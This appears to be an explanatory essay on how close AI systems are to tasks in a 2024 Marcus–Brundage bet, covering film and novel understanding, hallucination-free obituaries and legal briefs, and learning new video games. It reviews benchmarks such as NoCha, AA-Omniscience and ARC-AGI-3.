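For books and screenplays, a reader suggested a blind test. The judges would read unfamiliar works, some by AI and some by award-winning writers, and try to tell which were which. AI would pass if they grouped one of its texts with the award-winners. Hiding who wrote each work would keep the judges' feelings about AI out of the verdict. But asking them to spot the machine would make this something like the Turing test, which Marcus had wanted to replace. Asking which works deserve a prize, without telling the judges that a machine had written any, would be closer to the wording of the bet. The panel may run such a test, but the agreement doesn't require it.

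## Understanding films and novels

For the film task in the 2024 bet, AI must watch a mainstream film that it has not seen before, follow the plot twists and "know when to laugh". It must summarise the film without giving away spoilers or making anything up. It must also answer questions about who the characters are, what conflicts and motives they have, how these change and what the twist was. The novel task is similar. AI must read new mainstream novels and "reliably answer questions" that go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people". It may not read reviews for either task.

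Only the novel task contains the word "reliably", but the film task is also strict, since its summary can't contain a single invented event. Marcus and Brundage don't say whether "similar to the above" means that AI must summarise novels too. The phrase about ordinary people limits the questions to ones that an attentive reader with no training in literature should be able to answer. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* gave the 2022 versions of both tasks a 99% chance of being achieved before 2030.

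### How a system takes in a film or a book

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 67 books tested in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) averaged about 98,600 words, or 127,000 tokens. At that rate, a 150,000-word novel comes to about 194,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had a window of 128,000 tokens, too small for the novel. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same year, had a window of a million tokens.

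If a book is too long, developers can use retrieval. A program cuts the book into short passages, searches for those that best match the question, and gives the model only those. This works well if one passage contains the answer, but badly if the evidence is scattered through the book or the crucial passage has few words in common with the question.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,124 questions about 103 novels to compare reading a whole book with retrieving parts of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 79.6% correctly when it had the whole book, 60.6% when it could run up to eight searches, and 50.1% when it had three retrieved passages.

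Films are harder to fit into a system's input. At the usual 24 frames per second, a two-hour film has 172,800 frames, so many systems sample a few at equal intervals. A system that samples 256 frames gets one every 28 seconds. A two-second glance between two characters has about a 7% chance of being in the sample.

Dialogue takes up much less room. Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) found in *CineSubBench* that the subtitles in a collection of 1,012 films average 40,000 to 45,000 tokens per film, about a third of the length of a novel. But subtitles leave out who is speaking and where a scene begins. Some systems process the soundtrack directly, which preserves music and tone of voice. In others, one model describes each minute or so of film in writing, including the sound, and a second model answers questions from the descriptions.

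### Films and books already in the training data

A model may have learned a story in training, before anyone shows it the film or the book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from its opening words. A model can also learn a plot without being trained on the book's text, from the many reviews and summaries on the internet.

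Models can answer some questions about films without seeing them, which makes many tests easier than they look. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 old films. They first gave three leading models the questions with only each film's title and year. Each model got about 40% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, a score of 40% means it knows about a fifth of them.

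Summaries written from memory can also be wrong. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1, when asked to summarise the novel "The Man in the High Castle", described the television series instead.

Researchers have several ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Karpinska and colleagues used mostly new books, but those books won't stay new. In November 2024 the team added 164 pairs of claims from 13 more books, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. The team keeps most of the test private so that developers can't train on it.

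Du and colleagues used older books and removed every question that any of four models could answer without the text. This and other checks reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124, and the best score without the book was then 11.7%. But models are most likely to answer questions from memory when they concern the parts of a story that people discuss most online, and those are often the main points. The remaining questions may therefore be harder than the ones a judge would ask about a new novel.

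*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) used older films with few user reviews on IMDb. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 45.4% when given only each film's title and year, compared with 25% for guessing.

The judges of the 2024 bet can avoid most of this by choosing a film or novel that came out after the system's training ended and cutting off the system's access to the web. Researchers find this harder, at least with films, because studios guard their copyrights and a benchmark has to remain available for years. Bamman and colleagues therefore used only films that are probably in the public domain, the newest from 1963.

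### Tests on novels

The test by Karpinska and colleagues is called NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books they had read, of which 63 were published in 2023 or 2024 and four were classics. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ only in the false detail. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

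GPT-4o did best, with 55.8%. A second group of readers judged 152 of the claims and agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. That figure is for single claims, so it isn't quite comparable with GPT-4o's score, which is for pairs. If readers' mistakes are independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right.

The team also had readers judge how much of the book was needed to settle each of 121 pairs. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of them, while 48% required reasoning over the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% on the first kind and 41.6% on the second. They also did noticeably worse on fantasy and science fiction with elaborate invented worlds, where general knowledge helps less.

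One pair, published on NoCha's website, is about the fantasy novel "The Tainted Cup". Nusis, a character with the skills of an "Apoth", examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. The false claim is that she uses her skills to work out what type of portal the key opens, and the true claim is that she can't, despite her skills. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the object is the cure for a kind of poisoning, not a key, so there is no portal for Nusis to identify. To see this, a reader has to connect what the object is with Nusis's failure to identify a portal.

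A judge of the bet would more likely ask an open question, such as why Nusis can't tell what the key opens. A good answer is that the key is a cure and doesn't open anything. "The key is too complex for her" sounds plausible but fails because the reason is made up. "The book doesn't say" also fails, because an ordinary reader would make the connection even if no sentence in the book states it.

In NoCha, a model might accept the false claim because Nusis is skilled and the characters mention a key. It might also reject both claims because it can't find a sentence that supports either. The scoring doesn't detect a third kind of failure, in which a model labels both claims correctly for a bad reason. Karpinska and colleagues found that the models' explanations were often wrong even when their labels were right. A judge should count that as a failure, so 55.8% probably overstates what GPT-4o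 understood.

Models have improved since then. A commenter on Manifold once gave ChatGPT a short story about a man who hears patients behind a hospital fence chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole in the fence, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". ChatGPT's answer treated the numbers as arbitrary. Another commenter later reported that DeepSeek-R1's answer correctly explained that the patients were counting their victims. This is weak evidence, because the story is an old joke that may have been in DeepSeek-R1's training data, but the novel task is meant to test for this kind of difference in understanding.

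Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.6% on whole novels is better evidence. The English novels in that test averaged over 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of those in NoCha, and Gemini's accuracy did not fall as the books got longer. Du and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found errors in five, so even a perfect reader would not have scored 100%.

This test has a weakness as evidence for the bet, however. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia's accounts of the novels, after another step had removed criticism and subjective interpretation. Such questions are good for testing whether a model has followed the plot, but less good for testing whether it has understood what a novel implies without stating.

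Writers may be the best judges of whether a model has understood their stories. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), writers assessed models' summaries of their own short stories, which the models could not have seen before. The best summaries contained some interesting analysis of themes, and the models did as well on longer stories as on shorter ones. But even the best models made significant errors, and they were especially poor at recognising an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader is not supposed to believe.

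How far this is from "reliably" depends on how many questions the judges ask. If a system is right 79.6% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 10% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly. At the NoCha readers' rate of 97.4%, the chance is about 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore probably have failed a strict test in mid-2025. But the questions it answered had been filtered to be hard, and developers have released several generations of models since, so AI could do at least as well in December 2026. The novel task looks considerably closer to being achieved than the film task.

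### Tests on films

The two best tests with full-length films compare what a system gets from the pictures, the dialogue and its own memory. Zaranis and colleagues used 53 films and 868 pairs of true and false claims, with the same scoring as NoCha. They concentrated on events that viewers remember without rewatching, which suits the bet well. Bamman and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer from memory, which left 628 multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives 25% in both tests. The table shows the best model in each.

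| What the model received | Zaranis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bamman and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the film | 45.4% | 26.6% |
| Sampled pictures only | 37.9% | 39.3% |
| Dialogue only | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Pictures with subtitles or sound | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| People who watched the film | 84.1% | 82.0% |

In the first test, Gemini did better with only the title than with pictures from the whole film. Dialogue helped far more than pictures in both tests. Adding pictures to the subtitles raised the score by only five points in the first test. The gain was 13 points in the second, but the model received the complete video with its soundtrack, so some of that gain may come from music and voices.

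The pictures contain useful information, even though adding them produced only a small gain. For some claims about a single scene, Zaranis and colleagues had marked the moments that mattered. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro frames from those moments instead of frames from the whole film, along with the subtitles, its score on these claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right moment in two hours of material. Sampling more frames isn't a simple fix, since no model gained more than 3.6 points when Bamman and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 256.

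Some questions can't be answered from dialogue at all. Bamman and colleagues ask, for example, which character smokes, and which side of the bars the camera is on when Hildy comes to talk to a prisoner in "His Girl Friday". Both are fair questions for film scholars, but a judge of the bet would have little reason to ask about the camera. The inferences that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed in the other test are more relevant, because the bet specifically mentions motives. The model did well on what a film shows or states outright, but did worse when it had to infer intentions and causes.

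*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) describes a video test designed so that a model needs the pictures. People scored 80% on two of its three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 70% on one of them and 58% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. On the third task, people scored 44% and Gemini scored 30%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

None of these films was new. The exception among film tests is a competition described in *SF20K Competition 2025* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its final round used amateur short films released during the competition, between July and October 2025. Systems had to answer in their own words, and another model marked the answers. A model that received only the questions scored 14.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.7%, the winning system 65.7% and people 91.7%. The four leading teams all scored higher on these new films than on the older ones in the public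 round. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that the systems found films harder because they were new.

The winners relied on a small model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with some help from a larger one. Their system divided each film into shots, chose the most informative frames, described each shot and reasoned from the descriptions. It slightly outscored a model that processed the films directly and was more than 30 times the size of the small one. A system tailored to the task, within the bet's cost limits, may therefore be able to achieve more than the scores of general-purpose models suggest.

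The evidence for "previously unseen" films comes from short films that average only 12 minutes, a tenth the length of a typical feature. There seems to be no published result for unseen mainstream features. People who had watched the films are a fairer comparison than a perfect score. They got between 82% and 92% in these three tests, short of 100% partly because some questions were ambiguous and some details were easy to miss. AI was 20 to 26 points behind them.

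That gap may have narrowed. Gemini 3 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line of models, and by September 2026 Nayeem and colleagues were testing its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the models only subtitles and found that the models recovered a film's premise more reliably than its full course of events. To follow a plot twist, a model has to do the harder task of identifying the right turning points, their order and their causes.

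### Knowing when to laugh

No published test seems to cover laughing at the right moments in a full-length film. The closest work uses short videos. *Can Language Models Laugh at YouTube Short-form Videos?* (2023) introduced a collection of clips in which people had marked the time of each funny moment and explained the joke. Models at the time explained the jokes considerably better when given written descriptions of both the pictures and the sound. *SMILE-Next* (2026) has separate tasks for detecting, classifying and explaining laughter among people on screen.

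Knowing when to laugh at a film is much harder than detecting laughter on its soundtrack. Films seldom have a laugh track, and characters often keep a straight face through the funniest scenes. The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates tests that only require a model to label something as funny from those that require it to explain why. Its examples include cartoons and multi-panel comics, where the reader can see what the joke depends on, whereas a joke in a film may depend on something a character said an hour earlier.

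Judges could fairly easily test whether a system can tell what is funny in a film. They could record when a cinema audience laughs at a new comedy, ask the system to list the funny moments and explain why they are funny, and compare. People don't all laugh at the same things, so a system should only have to agree with the audience about as well as one viewer agrees with the rest.

### Summaries without spoilers or inventions

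Tests of spoiler avoidance mostly measure something easier than the bet requires. *MeReader* (Efaz, Bub and Podder, 2026) describes a reading assistant that answers questions about a book without revealing what happens later. In one of its 300 checks, a reader who is 55% of the way through "1984" asks about the glass paperweight that Winston bought, and the answer fails if it contains words such as "smashed". The assistant avoids spoilers by searching only the part of the book the reader has finished. In the bet, the system has watched the whole film and must decide for itself what to leave out.

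Summarizing a story without spoilers takes some judgement about the audience. The summary has to contain enough of the story to be useful, and no list of forbidden words can determine in advance which facts would spoil it. Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora*, found that the language of spoilers tends to be specific to each book. They trained a network to find spoilers in human-written reviews, so their work could help check a summary. The "spoiler-aware" summaries in the test by Nayeem and colleagues sound closer to the task, but they must include the climax and the ending.

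A summary also fails if it contains something that didn't happen. This is difficult to check automatically. *LongNovel* (2026) reports that language models were still poor at spotting invented content in summaries of novels, although the largest model in that study had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. For the bet, people who have seen the film can check the summary.

Omissions are harder to judge. *Attention Flows* (2026) found that models and people draw on systematically different parts of a novel when they summarise it. A summary could therefore contain no spoilers or invented details and still seem strange to someone who knows the story. The bet has no rule against that, so the judges would have to decide whether the system had followed the plot.

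## Writing obituaries and legal briefs without invented facts

Two tasks in the 2024 bet mention hallucination. One requires AI to write engaging brief biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, "without obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources". The other requires it to write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". A legal brief is a written argument to a court, and much of it relies on earlier court decisions. In September 2026, Marcus listed things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with. His first example was avoiding making things up.

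A single invented case fails a legal brief, while an obituary may contain an invention that isn't obvious. This makes the brief task sound stricter, but its rule covers only cases, so a brief with a made-up quotation from a real case would satisfy it.

### Why language models invent

A language model writes by choosing likely next words. If its training data give a famous person's birth year thousands of times, that year is far more likely than any other, and the model gets it right. For a little-known judge, the model may have learned what birth years in obituaries look like without learning this one. Many years are then about equally likely, and the model picks one, in a sentence that reads the same as if the year were known. Legal citations are especially easy to invent because they follow a regular format. An American one usually consists of the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation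 for a series of law reports and a page number.

Scoring rules can encourage guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing gains p points on average and never lowers the score. A model trained on such tests will learn to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average gain is p − (1 − p), so guessing raises the average score only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, p has to be above 90%. Obituaries are more like the last case, because the family will notice if the name of someone's primary school is wrong, while few readers will miss it if it is left out.

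Search helps by changing which words are likely. A program finds documents about the person and gives them to the model, and the most likely birth year is then the one in those documents. This goes wrong if the search finds someone else with the same name, or if the documents don't give the year and the model supplies one anyway. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from a firm that compares AI models, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" won't find the answer.

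A system can also leave out any fact it can't support. That works quite well in an obituary, where the writer chooses what to include, although an obituary that leaves out too much won't be engaging. In a brief, the system can check each citation after writing and drop the ones that fail. A system that invents one citation in a hundred has about a 60% chance of writing a 50-citation brief with no invented case. A check that catches 95% of inventions raises that chance to over 97%.

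### Checking a brief and checking a life

Computers can easily check whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a program from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes US court records. The program checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the project's database and flags those it can't find. A flagged case may be real, since no database is complete, but a cautious system can cite a different case instead. An invented citation may also happen to match the volume and page of an unrelated case, so the check should compare case names too.

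Scientific references are similarly easy to check. An audit of 111 million of them found at least 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone (Yin, 2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*).

Nobody keeps a comparable register of facts about people's lives. Suppose an obituary says that a chemist learned to sail from her father in Maine and in 1962 became the first woman to captain her university's team. A checker has to separate that sentence into at least five claims, find a source for each and decide which to believe when sources disagree. To confirm that she was the first woman, the checker needs to know about every earlier captain. If no source mentions her father's lessons, the model may have invented them, or a relative may have told a reporter about them.

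One way to measure a biography's accuracy is to split it into single claims and count how many a trusted source supports. This method counts a true claim as unsupported if the source omits it. Even a high score may not be enough, because if an obituary contains 60 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 60 are right is about 55%. The word "obvious" makes the bet much more lenient. If only one error in ten is obvious, the chance that the obituary has no obvious errors is about 94%.

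Some faults in briefs are harder to catch than invented cases. The table shows the four kinds of fault that Hicks lists and adds whether each would break the bet's rule on cases.

| Fault | What catches it | Breaks the rule on invented cases? |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | An automatic lookup | Yes |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case | No |
| A court has since overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case | No |
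| The brief concedes too much or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |

A Delaware dispute shows how little the rule against invented cases covers. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who, after the other side complained of made-up quotations, admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The bet's judges could still fail such a brief, because an argument that misdescribes the cases it cites is hardly cogent, but they would have to read those cases to find the errors.

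### How often models guess from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

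In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows little but seldom guesses, was next at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the most right answers, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. That is 12 of the 21 percentage points it failed to get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. Even the model with the most right answers guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer.

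Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, before the current version of its test came out, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. On OpenAI's own hallucination test, Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. The 51% and the 4.2% could both be correct, since the tests may well use different denominators, but only the 51% has a published definition.

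### What happens when models have the documents

How often a model guesses when answering from memory is weak evidence about a system that can look things up, because search supplies many of the facts the model would otherwise guess. The best evidence on legal work is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In a typical task, a model reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership. Three AI models grade the work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. A "material" hallucination, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. The overall score is the share of tasks with every criterion met and no material hallucination, averaged over the three graders.

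| Model, at maximum effort | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

When answering from memory, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 guess about equally often, at 51% and roughly 57%, though these rates come from different versions of the test. With documents to work from, Claude had about 25 times as many material hallucinations per task as GPT-6 Astra, a difference no one would have expected from their guessing rates.

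Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so at least about 97% of its responses contained none. Yet it met every criterion on only about a fifth of the tasks. In legal work, the best systems now more often miss something a careful lawyer would have included, or get a point wrong, than invent facts. This is only indirect evidence about briefs, because many of the tasks call for other documents and the hallucination check covers only the sources supplied. It doesn't test whether a model invents a precedent when it has to find one itself.

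Earlier legal research tools invented far more, even with search. In 2023, LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and two other companies made similar claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, assessed the leading tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Hallucination-Free?* counts any made-up false information as a hallucination, so those rates cover more than invented cases. The tools are now several generations old.

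### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of decisions about such filings. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

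The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools, but some of it may reflect a delay in adding decisions to the database. If these figures cover the whole database, 944 of its decisions date from before 2026, 232 more than it held when the year began. Charlotin evidently keeps finding older decisions, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise.

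These incidents are poor evidence about what AI can achieve. The database contains only failures, and nobody knows how many sound briefs people wrote with AI in the same period. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". Most of the people involved had also skipped a free lookup that takes minutes and would probably have caught most of the invented cases. The 2024 bet allows a system to run such a lookup.

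Users still have to check citations from specialist legal tools. Entries from April 2026 list LexisNexis and CoCounsel, another legal research product, as the tools behind invented cases, including seven in a single matter. The careless users also include an arbitrator, whose award a Quebec court annulled that month because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

### Comparisons with lawyers

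A brief must also persuade. The best evidence would be a blind comparison of briefs by AI and by practising lawyers for the same side of the same case. The closest published comparisons use other kinds of legal writing. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing who had written them. AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 pairings (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The result is impressive, but answering a question about contract law doesn't require building a case from a client's evidence or responding to an opponent.

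AI did worse in tests of longer legal writing. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) entered a model in the exams that five student-run law reviews use to choose their members. At one school it came 131st out of 291 applicants, and the cutoff was 58th. At four of the five it scored below every successful candidate. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that the best models could pass multiple-choice exams in Indian law, but none matched a top human candidate in long-form writing. The models cited authorities imprecisely and didn't follow the structure a particular court expects. All these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of which skills lagged than of how far they lag today.

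Two projects have looked at briefs themselves. *BriefMe* (2025) draws on briefs filed with the US Supreme Court, but it tests only parts of the job, such as finding a precedent that supports a given claim. A more recent study by Harvey, the legal AI company whose tasks Artificial Analysis uses, tested AI-written briefs. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Human lawyers make such mistakes too, so without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI's briefs are worse than the average lawyer's.

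Lawyers should grade the briefs. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI-written answers from an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and the model gave far higher marks than the human examining committee did. GPT-4o gave a lot of credit for the use of legal provisions and for logical flow, and largely overlooked weaknesses the committee had pointed out. Newer models may grade better, but a panel that relied on one would risk rewarding a brief that sounds good but has weaknesses a lawyer would catch.

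### What a fair test would look like

For briefs, the judges could choose recent disputes in which lawyers filed briefs after the system's training ended. The system would get the same evidence and earlier filings as the lawyers, plus a legal database, but not the brief it was competing with. Looking up the citations would catch invented cases, and experienced litigators would then rank the briefs without knowing which came from AI. The bet sets no number of briefs, but twenty, the number of papers in the proof task, would be enough to expose a system that succeeds only occasionally. Computing costs would be trivial next to the suggested $1 million, since Astra for Law cost about $7 per task in the legal benchmark. A system that checks its citations would probably meet the requirement not to invent cases. It is much less certain that its briefs would be persuasive enough, partly because the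 bet doesn't specify which lawyers they have to match.

An obituary test needs more decisions from the judges. They could choose people who died after the system's training ended, including some with little written about them. The film and novel tasks forbid AI to read reviews, but the obituary task doesn't forbid it to read other newspapers' obituaries, which would make the facts much easier to find. New York Times reporters usually talk to relatives and colleagues, which a system working only from published documents can't do, so a fair comparison would give it the reporter's notes or let it email questions. Editors could judge the writing blind while fact-checkers traced each claim to a source.

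The judges would also have to decide who a hallucination must be "obvious" to. A brother would notice a wrong birthplace that most readers would miss. If ordinary readers set the standard, today's systems may well be able to pass when good sources exist. If the family sets it, a single invented detail could be enough to fail.

Marcus cited no test of either kind in September 2026, when he put the number of solved tasks at about zero.

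## Learning a new video game

The video game task requires AI to "master the basics of almost any new video game" within minutes or hours, and to solve original puzzles in the game's world. The basics are roughly what a person learns in an evening.

Champion programs for particular games are poor evidence that AI can learn a new one. Such a program usually trains on one game, often over millions of matches, and may fail if the game changes slightly, as DeepMind's Breakout player did. Someone starting a new game has only a few tries to discover the rules, and in many games has to act before an opponent does. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reports that people who thought aloud while playing unfamiliar games drew on prior knowledge, explored, and revised their understanding as they went.

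A language model's network normally doesn't change while it plays a game, so the model can use what it has learned about the game only if that information is in its input. Software called a harness supplies the input. It shows the model the state of the game, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the input. If the harness deletes a note about what a lever does, the model has to work that out again.

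### Games without instructions

The best evidence on new games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space and movement (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

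The designers also tried to make every game new. They wrote programs to solve the games and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was half as long as two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The records of the public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and testers asked people to wrap up after 20. People would probably have done better with the hours that the bet allows.

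Scores depend on the number of actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level used h actions and the AI used a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and levels the AI doesn't finish score zero.

This scoring is stricter than the bet in one respect. A system that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score only 25%, although a judge could reasonably say it had mastered the basics. The baseline is higher than typical human performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

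### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The table shows how quickly the official scores rose. The May figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The provider adapter uses the memory features a company has built for its own model.

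| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, OpenAI's researchers looked into the low scores and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens.

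The researchers then kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. It scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort, so memory of earlier play evidently helped more than extra reasoning about each move.

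Astra's higher score required improvements in both the model and the software. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software, but GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, on easier games. With the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since it wants to compare models under equal conditions. But the adapter score is more relevant to the bet, because Marcus and Brundage ask what AI systems can do, and memory is part of a system. The human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next.

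With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient, even against an AI that could finish the games.

Astra's records give some idea of how it learned. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for a step in a plan to move coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no coding tools or even a scratch pad, so this test isn't a fair comparison with them.

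### Reasons to doubt the scores

Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but companies can still train models on large numbers of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. One of Google's models used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. If developers trained a model on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, a perfect score would be weaker evidence that the model could learn other kinds of games.

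Some of the early failures may have come from trouble with visual and spatial reasoning. In *DiG-bench* (2026), people were no more efficient than Gemini 3.1 Pro on text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, although the model scored 0.4% on the original benchmark. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are spatial and don't translate exactly into text.

The ARC Prize Foundation argued that seeing the grid was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run code on its record of earlier screens, which may well have made them easier to interpret. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a problem with perception.

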